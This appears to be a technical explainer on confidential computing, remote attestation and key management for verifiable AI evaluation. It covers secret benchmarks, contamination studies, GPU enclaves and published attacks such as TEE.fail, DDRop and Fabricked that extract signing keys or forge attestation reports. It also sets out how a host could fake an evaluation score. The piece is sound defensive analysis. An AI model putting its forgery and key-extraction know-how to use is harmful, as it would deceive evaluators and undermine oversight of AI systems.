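# Confidential computing, remote attestation and key management for verifiable AI evaluation

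## Why outsiders cannot check an AI evaluation, and the tools that could let them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Usually someone asks the model a fixed set of questions, a program scores the answers, and a company, research group or government institute publishes the score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators rely on them. Readers mostly have to trust the publisher's account of how a score was produced.

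Three techniques from cloud computing could let outsiders check an AI evaluation. Confidential computing runs a program in a part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation gives people elsewhere signed evidence of which program is running there. Key management controls where encrypted data, such as a model or a set of test questions, can be decrypted.

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 questions and shown them to nobody. A model owner keeps its model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model. The evaluator and the model owner want a score out of 1,000 that an outsider could believe. A third party, the host, runs the computer.

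### The deadlock

The easy way to run the test is through the model owner's API, the online interface customers use to send text to a model and get answers back. All 1,000 questions then arrive in readable form on the owner's machines. The owner can promise not to store them, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found it unclear whether developers apply their "zero data retention" options to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify compliance.

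ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on reasoning puzzles, requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It acknowledges that some questions may still leak over time, which is why it calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles, since a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. Not every customer can get a zero-retention agreement. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who wanted to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to allow 30 days of data retention.

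The evaluator could instead ask for the weights and run the test on its own machines. This is trivial if the developer has published the weights. If not, the evaluator is asking for something that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The theft of such weights has also become a national-security worry. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Google DeepMind, which piloted an enclave-based alternative in 2026, describes the same choice from the developer's side in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026): either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights.

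Bucknall and colleagues formalize the deadlock. Let $P_M$ be the information the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same sets with the roles swapped. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. If the evaluator insists on running the model itself, the weights are in $P_M \cap R_E$. The model owner doesn't need the evaluator's questions, but it does want assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch every query, which puts the questions in $P_E \cap R_M$. The conflict is therefore partly about assurance, which each side might be able to get without reading the other's secrets.

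A neutral go-between who sees everything would be one such route, but both sides would have to find somebody they trust, and the owner would have to give up some control. There is also a case against keeping the questions secret at all. After the evaluation group METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but reply that owners can instead give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the owner already knew.

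### What leaked questions do to a score

Keeping test questions secret is worth this trouble only if leaked questions distort scores. Researchers call this problem contamination. When test questions appear in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers instead of working them out.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how common benchmark leakage is. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, then compared how well 31 open models predicted the original and paraphrased wording. A model that predicts the original much better was probably trained on it. They concluded that about half of the models may have trained on the benchmarks' training problems. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it is for Trask and colleagues, who cite it as strong,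 because Xu and colleagues consider training on such problems acceptable and object mainly to developers who don't disclose it. They had less evidence of training on test questions, though one model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every five-token snippet they sampled from 25 problems in the MATH test set.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination raises scores. They trained small language models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set into the training text. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of clean models, but at about 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to the baseline of practically zero, because the models had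 memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over.

The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to a frontier model. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, which suggests that the problem grows with scale. But extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, and did so more readily in the larger models, which suggests the opposite. On these numbers, one stray copy of the 1,000 questions might do little to the score, but many copies, or deliberate training on the questions, could make it worthless.

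The newest evidence comes from full-sized models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a paper from late 2026, examines four public base models (models fresh from initial training, before any tuning for chat) on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it has answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test together with their reference answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a question-answering test. If every leaked item counts as wrong, its average falls from 85.17 to 68.55, and it drops from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses only 1.5 points under the same rule. The detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, since the model could presumably have answered some of those items unaided.

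These benchmarks are all public, so anyone can copy them from the web. None of the three studies documents a developer training on questions that arrived through its own API. The case for hiding questions from developers rests on how much damage such a leak could do and how hard it would be for outsiders to notice.

### Four claims behind one number

Now say the model owner announces a score of 870 out of 1,000. A sceptical reader may want proof of four separate claims.

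1. Which test code ran. Scoring code can be wrong without anyone intending it. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a public evaluation tool, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, that gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%.
2. Which weights it ran on. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner has a commercial reason to submit one version for testing and sell another. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and changed their behaviour. An AI developer would not even need a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.
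3. Which questions went in. The evaluator may have used all 1,000 secret questions, or swapped the hardest 100 for easier ones, or fallen back on an older set that has been public for a year.
4. That the reported result came out of that run. Nothing stops somebody from typing 870 into a press release after a run that gave 780.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A published scoring program, for example, provides no evidence about the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) notes that benchmarks typically offer no verifiable results. It proposes loading the model, the audit code and the dataset together into protected hardware, running the test there, and publishing the attested result in a public registry.

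Even if all four claims hold and every score is genuine, a lab can mislead outsiders by choosing which scores to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier lab tried 27 private model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the top scorer.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The protected hardware depends on a few pieces of ordinary cryptography, the same ones that secure web traffic.

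A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes input of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. So the evaluator can publish the hash of the 1,000 questions today, reveal none of them, and prove a year later which questions they were. The questions stay hidden because nobody can guess the whole file. A hash of the word "yes" would not hide it, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare.

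Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the file. It is fast, which matters for model weights that can run to hundreds of gigabytes, but the two sides must first share the key. Public-key encryption avoids this by using a pair of keys. The recipient publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, so anyone can encrypt a file that only the recipient can decrypt. Because public-key encryption is slow, people normally encrypt a large file with a symmetric key and use the recipient's public key to encrypt only that symmetric key, which they then send with the file.

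A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A signed "870 out of 1,000" therefore shows which key signed it and that nobody changed the number afterwards, but not that the number is true.

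The person checking a signature still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or chip. The certificate signer's key needs a certificate too, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the checker already trusts. A browser follows one whenever it opens a secure website. In confidential computing, the chain runs from an individual chip up to its manufacturer.

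### Enclaves and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit. But to run the model on the questions, a computer has to decrypt both, and whoever controls the machine can then normally read them from memory. An enclave, usually called a "trusted execution environment" (TEE) in the engineering literature, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, destroys it when the enclave stops, and keeps it where no software, including the host's, can read it.

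The evaluator still needs a way to confirm that a program is actually running in an enclave. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* illustrates the problem with a man named Phil. Bursell asks Phil to run a program in an enclave because he doesn't trust Phil not to meddle with it. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell has only Phil's word for it, and he doesn't trust Phil.

Remote attestation replaces the host's word with evidence from the chip. For the 1,000-question test it could go like this:

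1. The model owner encrypts the weights with one symmetric key, and the evaluator encrypts the questions with another. Both files can now sit on the host's disk, where the host can make nothing of them.
2. The host starts the enclave. As the software loads, from firmware and operating system up to the test program, each layer hashes the next one before passing control to it. These hashes are the measurements.
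3. The evaluator sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip returns an attestation report: the measurements, the enclave's settings and the nonce, under a signature whose key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Without the nonce, a dishonest host could replay last week's report from a different enclave. The model owner makes the same request with a nonce of its own.
4. A verifier checks the report. This can be each party for itself or a service it trusts. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce.
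5. If everything matches, a key broker releases the decryption key. A key broker is a service that hands out a key only to an enclave whose attestation report satisfies a set policy. The model owner's broker sends the key to the weights and the evaluator's broker the key to the questions. The enclave generated a key pair of its own at start-up and put the public key into the report, so the brokers can encrypt their messages to that key, and the host passes along messages it cannot open.
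6. The test program decrypts both files inside the enclave, runs the questions, scores the answers and signs the result with the enclave's private key. Then the enclave shuts down, and its memory key goes with it.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same sequence for the company's graphics processors, with verification first and model decryption keys afterwards.

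In this sequence, the measurements identify the test code that ran, but they do not cover the weights or the questions, which arrive after the software has loaded. The test program therefore has to hash both files and include the hashes with the score in the signed result. A reader who trusts the program can then link the score to a specific set of weights and a specific set of questions without seeing either.

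Most commercial model services do not offer enclave-protected inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock provides it through its API, although both companies sell enclaves as separate products. A score obtained through those APIs comes with no attestation report.

### The trust that remains

Both parties still have to trust the chip manufacturer to be honest and competent. It burns secret numbers into each chip, issues the certificates that authenticate the chip's keys, and writes the lowest layers of firmware, whose source code outsiders cannot see. If the secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, an attacker could forge reports that let an ordinary computer pass the verifier's checks as an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the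 strength of the evidence also depends on the enclave design and on whether the list of reference values is up to date.

The parties must also assume that the manufacturer does not collude with the host. The host has the machine but lacks the chip's secrets. With help from the manufacturer, which can certify any key, it could read the weights and the questions, or sign a report for software that never ran. Trask and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on this assumption. They also argue that the closed firmware is less worrying than it looks, because it is identical for every user of the chip, so a host cannot use it to single out one victim.

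A university group testing a chatbot can probably accept this assumption, but a government with classified questions might not if the host and the manufacturer both answer to a foreign state. The roles are also less separate when one company holds several of them, as in the 2026 pilot, where Google was the model owner, the host and the operator of the service that checked the reports.

Attestation identifies the software an enclave runs but does not show that the software is trustworthy, even if the chip is sound and the host is honest. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that runs a remote-login service with its firewall off, so an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed the report. An enclave might also run an opaque program that copies the user's data to the outside. In both cases, the signature is valid and the measurements are accurate.

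The same could happen with the 1,000 questions. If the test program contains a line that sends each question to the model owner for debugging, the chip hashes that program like any other. The evaluator is safe only if somebody read the code before adding its hash to the reference values. Honest mistakes get through too. If the harness with the scoring bug had run inside an enclave, it would have produced a wrong score with a valid signature.

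## Choosing the hardware and judging how far to trust it

The evaluator and the model owner have to agree on a machine. An enclave needs a processor built for it, and the products on sale differ in how much of the computer they isolate, how large a model they can hold and whose key signs the attestation report. Researchers have broken most of these products at some point. Such a break can expose the model's weights and the evaluation questions, and it can let somebody fake the evidence behind the score.

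### Enclaves on the main processor

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single running program from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. This keeps the trusted computing base small, so an auditor has to read only that program and its libraries. However, programmers have to write software specifically for SGX. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes early SGX as short of memory and dependent on purpose-built software. Newer server chips offer Scalable SGX, which covers far more memory but still protects only work on the main processor (CPU), where a large language model runs very slowly. In an evaluation, SGX is best suited to a scoring program, a key broker or a small model.

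Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate a virtual machine instead. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that creates and runs virtual machines on a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the customer packs the program into an image file, which the build process measures, and that the running enclave can reach the outside only through a fixed tunnel. A Nitro enclave has no GPU, so it too suits small models.

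Amazon is the host, designed the isolation and controls the signing keys, so nobody can rely on the host and the manufacturer being separate companies. Customers instead get a system designed to shut out Amazon's own staff, a guarantee to that effect in the service terms, and an outside review by the security firm NCC Group.

Secrets can leak through the tunnel if the program uses it badly. Gloria Z imagines a user who runs an AI assistant in a Nitro enclave and confirms by attestation that it is the image they chose. The assistant still sends every prompt to Anthropic's API, which is outside the enclave. An evaluator who put only the test program in an enclave and called the model through its API would expose the 1,000 questions the same way.

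AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX turn an entire virtual machine into an enclave. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. SEV-SNP encrypts that memory and keeps a table recording the owner of each page. A security co-processor on the AMD chip fills in the table at start-up and signs the attestation reports. In TDX, trusted firmware controls the tables that map the virtual machine's memory, and the processor encrypts those tables.

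Most recent designs use these enclaves because ordinary AI software runs in them with little or no change. Their trusted computing base is larger, however, because the virtual machine includes an operating system and its services, any of which may have a flaw. The hypervisor also still manages the machine. It cannot read the encrypted memory, but it can observe which parts of memory the enclave accesses and when, and it can switch the enclave off.

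### One batch of questions, from CPU to GPU and back

Large models run on GPUs, and a GPU is a separate device with its own memory. If only the CPU has an enclave, the protection stops at the connection between the two. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a private chat service on NVIDIA's H100, from the company's Hopper generation, which they call the first GPU to support confidential computing. They paired it with an AMD processor running SEV-SNP. The same arrangement would serve the evaluator, and a batch of 32 questions would travel through it like this:

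1. The enclave on the CPU starts and asks the GPU for an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key of its own, whose certificate chain ends at NVIDIA. The enclave checks that it is dealing with a genuine GPU in confidential mode, and the two set up a session with a secret key. Because the session depends on the GPU's proven identity, the host can't quietly put another device in between.
2. The enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and sends them across. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory, where they stay for the whole run.
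3. The test program decrypts the 32 questions and turns them into tokens, the word fragments a language model works on. Up to this point the readable text exists only inside the CPU enclave.
4. The enclave encrypts the tokens for the GPU and places them in a buffer that both devices can reach. The host can see the buffer but finds only ciphertext there. The commands that start each calculation also travel encrypted.
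5. The GPU decrypts the tokens and runs the model. In confidential mode it switches off debugging tools and performance counters, which could otherwise give away what it is computing.
6. Each new token of the answers goes back encrypted. The CPU enclave decrypts it, and the test program assembles the answers and scores them.

Accounts differ on whether the GPU's memory is encrypted in step 5. Biderman and colleagues write that all code and data on the H100 are encrypted, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that hold the data unencrypted in their private memory. The GPU has to multiply unencrypted numbers in either case. For planning, a model owner should assume that its weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory and that only access rules keep the host from reading them.

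The host can also time the transfers and count the bytes. Since tokens come back step by step, it might be able to estimate how long the answers are. This hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but it might for a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because refusals tend to be short.

Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on a machine rented from Microsoft Azure, where part of the virtual machine's code was closed. They therefore state that their demonstration requires trust in Azure, although their design aims to remove trust in the cloud provider. An evaluator who rents a confidential GPU should ask who supplies the lowest layers of software inside the enclave and whether outsiders can inspect them.

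### Two ways to bring in an accelerator

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic sort the possible designs by what the accelerator (a GPU or similar AI chip) can do itself. An accelerator with native support isolates its own memory, encrypts and decrypts its traffic, and signs its own reports. The 32 questions went through a design with native support and two enclaves, one on each device.

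Native support also allows a design with a single enclave, on the accelerator. The decryption key is available only there, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it cannot decrypt. That would remove the CPU's software from the trusted computing base. This design suits a chat service better than an evaluation, because an evaluation's test program must read and score the answers, and such programs normally run on a CPU.

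A bridge extends a CPU's enclave to an accelerator that lacks these features. Either hardware rules allow only the enclave to reach the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge is not fully secure, because data crosses from CPU to GPU unencrypted. The accelerator also cannot provide signed evidence that it is genuine or properly configured, so a reader of the evaluation score has only the CPU's evidence.

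### How large a model fits

Biderman and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters on an H100. At two bytes per parameter, the largest of these takes up 64 GB. The common version of the H100 has 80 GB of memory, so many open models fit on one. The largest models, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic put at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, need several GPUs.

Those GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The results are derived from the questions and the weights, so a readable link would leak information about both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their 2025 analysis. NVIDIA has since described Blackwell systems, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, that encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. An NVIDIA verification service checks each GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, which can come from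 SEV-SNP or TDX.

NVIDIA has run a 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, on an HGX B300 inside a TDX enclave, with a throughput loss of at most 7.5% in its own measurements. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up about 400 GB. Eight of these GPUs have a little over 2 TB of memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model at the same precision. A three-trillion-parameter model would need either lower precision or a second server, and traffic between servers uses other kinds of links, which NVIDIA's account of the eight-GPU systems does not cover. Gloria Z still lists the size of frontier models as an open problem and notes that researchers have tested their verification protocols mainly with small models on a CPU.

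The four options compare as follows.

| Option | What the hardware isolates | Model that fits | Whose key signs | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program and its memory | Small, on the CPU | A key that Intel certifies | Memory-access patterns |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine behind a fixed tunnel | Small, on the CPU | Amazon's | The whole enclave, if Amazon breaks its guarantee |
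| SEV-SNP or TDX alone | A whole virtual machine with encrypted memory | Small, on the CPU | A key that AMD or Intel certifies | Memory-access patterns; flaws in the enclave's operating system |
| SEV-SNP or TDX with NVIDIA GPUs | The virtual machine, the GPUs and the traffic between them | About 32 billion parameters on one H100; hundreds of billions on eight Blackwell GPUs | One key certified by NVIDIA and one by AMD or Intel | Size and timing of transfers; plain data in GPU memory, if its access rules fail |

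Much of this hardware can be rented. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service for parties who want to compute on each other's secrets, now supports Hopper GPUs. Google is also previewing enclaves with a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, in every region where it rents that machine type. The announcement lists AMD SEV, not SEV-SNP, for that preview. An evaluator should ask which one the preview uses, because the SNP extension protects an enclave's memory against tampering by the hypervisor. Apple has chosen TDX and Blackwell GPUs to run its Private Cloud Compute service on Google's machines.

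### Known weaknesses

A manufacturer's threat model lists the attackers its product should withstand. Intel and AMD both promise protection from a malicious hypervisor, and both exclude someone who tampers with the hardware itself. For anyone choosing a machine, whether the threat model covers an attack matters more than which attack it is, because manufacturers usually fix only the attacks it covers.

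Five attacks of the past two years required physical access to the server:

- BadRAM broke SEV-SNP's memory protection and allowed fake attestation reports, for an attacker who could tamper with a memory module using equipment that cost under $10 according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, and AMD rated it medium severity and issued a firmware fix.
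- Battering RAM exposed and altered protected memory in SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with the older DDR4 type of memory, for an attacker with brief access to the motherboard and a device that cost KU Leuven researchers under 50 euros, and both manufacturers called it out of scope.
- WireTap broke the secrecy of SGX memory, including the keys that sign reports, for an attacker with physical access to a DDR4 server, and Intel declared it out of scope and did not plan to list it as a vulnerability.
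- TEE.fail extracted signing keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines with current DDR5 memory, for an attacker who had physical access and, as Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out, control of the operating system's core, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) answered that no mitigation would follow, while Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope.
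- DDRop, from September 2026, defeated the assumption that a processor reads back the latest data it wrote, on TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, for an attacker who controlled the server's software and could briefly open the machine, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both manufacturers placed it outside their threat models.

These attacks have a common cause. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that cloud enclave designs leave out a guarantee of freshness so that they can cover a large amount of memory. The processor can decrypt the data it reads but cannot check whether that data is current. Intel concedes a similar weakness in its standard memory encryption, which it says offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical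 capabilities. Because the weakness is in the hardware design, a simple software patch will not remove it.

A second set of attacks worked without opening the machine, which puts them within reach of anyone who controls the host's software:

- StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, let an attacker with privileged control of the server run code inside SEV-SNP enclaves, and AMD, as The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports, rated it medium severity and had released updates in July and October 2025.
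- Fabricked, disclosed in April, gave a malicious host full access to SEV-SNP memory and the ability to forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD responded with firmware updates.
- Mior, disclosed in November, broke the same two guarantees for an attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, and AMD has listed a firmware fix dated August 12.
- Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, let an attacker who controlled the hypervisor read secrets from SEV-SNP enclaves, among them a disk-encryption key, and AMD has listed a fix for this one too.
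- TDXRay let a host trace which parts of memory a TDX enclave used, and AMD's *TDXRay* classes such techniques as known and out of scope for its own chips.

TDXRay is a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from the enclave's behaviour. Its place on the list shows that "out of scope" covers more than physical attacks, since AMD also leaves this kind of leak to software developers and advises them to write programs whose timing does not depend on secret data. Model owners have reason to take side channels seriously, because HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights through one.

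AMD appears far more often than Intel in the list of host-only attacks, but this is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. Some of the same ETH Zurich researchers worked on Fabricked, Mior and an earlier attack on the same part of SEV-SNP, so the list partly reflects where one group has looked. Software-only attacks have also broken TDX, including TDXdown and Heckler in 2024. Some of the tests were also narrow. Mior tested its attack on one model of AMD's newest server chip, where it succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, and suspects that two older generations are also vulnerable but did not test them.

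How much the physical attacks matter depends on what is at stake. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the industry's definition of confidential computing, under which it should make spying on an enclave uneconomic. The parts for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and those for DDRop under $200, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. The hardware therefore fails that standard against an attacker with physical access to the machine. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper also cites a RAND report with five security levels for model weights. RAND recommends the top two levels for models with dangerous capabilities, and both require enclaves to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say they don't promise that protection.

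### What a stolen signing key does to a score

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory steals whatever is in that enclave. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge reports without having the chip. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated this by forging a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

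The GPU's separate key does not protect GPU attestation from this attack. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode uses the CPU enclave as its anchor, so their attack breaks GPU attestation too. They could run AI workloads without any enclave protection and still pass the check.

A forger with such a key could present an ordinary computer as the approved enclave, so that the key brokers send it the keys to the weights and the questions. The forger could also run nothing and sign a statement that the approved test program ran on the approved weights and returned 870 out of 1,000.

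The second possibility changes who counts as an attacker. Confidential computing was developed to protect a customer's secrets from a host who might want to read them. In an evaluation, the model owner may have a motive to cheat, because it could benefit greatly from a better score. If it is also the host, as Google was in its 2026 pilot, it has the server, trained staff and as much time as it likes. No source describes an AI company cheating this way, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

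The key can come from any genuine chip of an accepted type, not just one in the server that supposedly ran the test. A forger could buy a second-hand server, take it apart at home and use the key from its chip. Guarding the evaluation server does not prevent this unless the verifier also knows which chips are in the guarded room.

A leaked key also casts doubt on old results. A nonce protects only the verifier who chose it, at the time of the check. If a key leaks later, a forger can produce a report with any nonce and any date, and someone reading a stored report a year on cannot tell whether it is genuine from the nonce. A transparency log helps if someone entered the report before the leak.

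Fabricked and Mior achieve a similar result without stealing a key, because they get a real chip to sign a false measurement. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious virtual machine could pass for a harmless one. These attacks are easier to contain than a stolen key, since the attacker has to keep a vulnerable machine running and a firmware update stops the attack. The update does not restore trust in scores that a vulnerable machine has already signed. If a test ran on SEV-SNP in October 2026, readers learned in November that its host might have been able to forge the report, and they cannot tell from the report whether it did.

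### Defences and their limits

The easiest precaution is to require recent firmware. An attestation report includes the version numbers of the chip's firmware, so a verifier can reject anything older than a set minimum (a later section explains how). Gloria Z recommends treating older versions as insecure as soon as a flaw is known. A minimum version protects against StackWarp, Skyfall and other attacks that AMD has fixed, but fixes take time to arrive. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD listed its Mior firmware with an August date and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, a month after the attack became public. Until a fix arrives, an evaluator can wait, switch to another manufacturer or accept the risk. A minimum version doesn't protect against TEE.fail, which extracted keys from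 fully updated machines.

Some settings reduce the risk further. On its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, Intel offers a mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory, which it says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The DDRop team demonstrated two of its TDX results, reading a victim's memory and switching on debugging, only in the default mode. The optional mode doesn't eliminate the risk, however, because integrity checks alone don't establish freshness. For StackWarp, one of its discoverers advises operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, on machines with high integrity requirements.

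When a signing key is known to have leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject the key. But leaks can be hard to detect. The KU Leuven researchers say that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a forger who uses a stolen key to fake just one impressive score a year would be hard to notice. Revocation can also cast doubt on genuine reports that the key signed before it was stolen.

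To defend against physical attacks, the parties could place the server with a neutral host, such as a university or an auditing firm, that keeps it in a locked cage under cameras. This removes the model owner's easiest way to forge a score and the evaluator's easiest way to get the weights, but both sides then depend on the host's staff. SecurityWeek's article on Battering RAM lists cloud employees, data-center technicians, police and people in the supply chain among those who might get the access needed for an attack. A neutral building keeps out only some of them, and somebody could tamper with the server before delivery. The host also controls the hypervisor, so an attack like Mior remains possible until the firmware is up to date. For agreements between states, Gloria Z considers key extraction relatively easy, because the party under inspection has the chips in its own buildings.

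Custody is of little use to a distant reader without evidence that the report came from the guarded machine. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which platform certificates they hold, so that a verifier can tell whose machines it is dealing with. A verifier could then accept only chips on the neutral host's list and reject reports signed with a key from the forger's own second-hand server. This makes the list the most useful addition to custody. The verifier must still trust the host about which machines it has and where they are, since the certificate identifies only the chip. The list also doesn't help if someone has extracted a listed chip's key, because the forged reports will carry the right identity.

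Finally, the parties might divide their trust between manufacturers. They could run the same test on an AMD machine and an Intel machine with separate hosts, and publish the score only if both runs agree. A forger would then need keys from both companies. Gloria Z similarly argues that trust could rest on several parties' keys, and that depending only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable in an international agreement. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so dividing trust among them would not address that concern.

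Using two machines strengthens the proof but makes the secrets less safe, because the weights and questions are in two places and a break in either one exposes them. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both manufacturers, so the second machine adds less independence than it seems to. Both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs, so the GPU half of the evidence would depend on a single company. Small differences in arithmetic between the machines might also change a few answers, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how much disagreement to tolerate.

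Open chip designs could eventually make the manufacturer easier to check. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security components, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products. An outsider can inspect a published design but can't yet verify whether the factory built it faithfully or who else has a copy of the keys.

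## Preparing software that outsiders can identify

The parties now have a machine and need software to run on it. Both will send their secrets to any enclave with the right measurements, so an outsider has to know how those measurements are produced and which source code they correspond to.

### Hashing each layer before it starts

An enclave that covers a whole virtual machine starts in stages. The firmware loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then starts a container, which packages the evaluation's test program with the libraries it needs. Each stage hashes the next, a process called measured boot, so the firmware records a tampered kernel's hash before that kernel runs.

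The kernel cannot erase that record afterwards. TDX keeps the hashes in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. A Linux kernel patch posted on Patchew (2025) describes one register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four more that software can extend later. Extending a register means replacing its value as follows:

$$R_{new} = H(R_{old} \,\|\, H(\text{layer}))$$

$H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Each new value therefore depends on everything loaded so far.

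To illustrate the effect, suppose a toy hash multiplies the old register value by 7 and the layer's hash by 3, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0.

| Layer | Layer's hash, approved software | Register | Layer's hash, altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Kernel | 45 | 87 | 46 | 90 |
| Container with the test program | 30 | 99 | 30 | 20 |

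The final value changes from 99 to 20 even though the container is the same in both runs. Order matters too, since loading the kernel before the firmware would give 57. An attacker with the altered kernel could easily cheat this toy hash by swapping in a container whose hash is 23, so that the register ends at 99 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with the 384-bit hash that TDX uses.

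SEV-SNP has a single measurement, taken at launch, which normally covers only the firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors. Wilke and Scopelliti (2024), in *SNPGuard*, put together open-source tools that extend it to the other layers:

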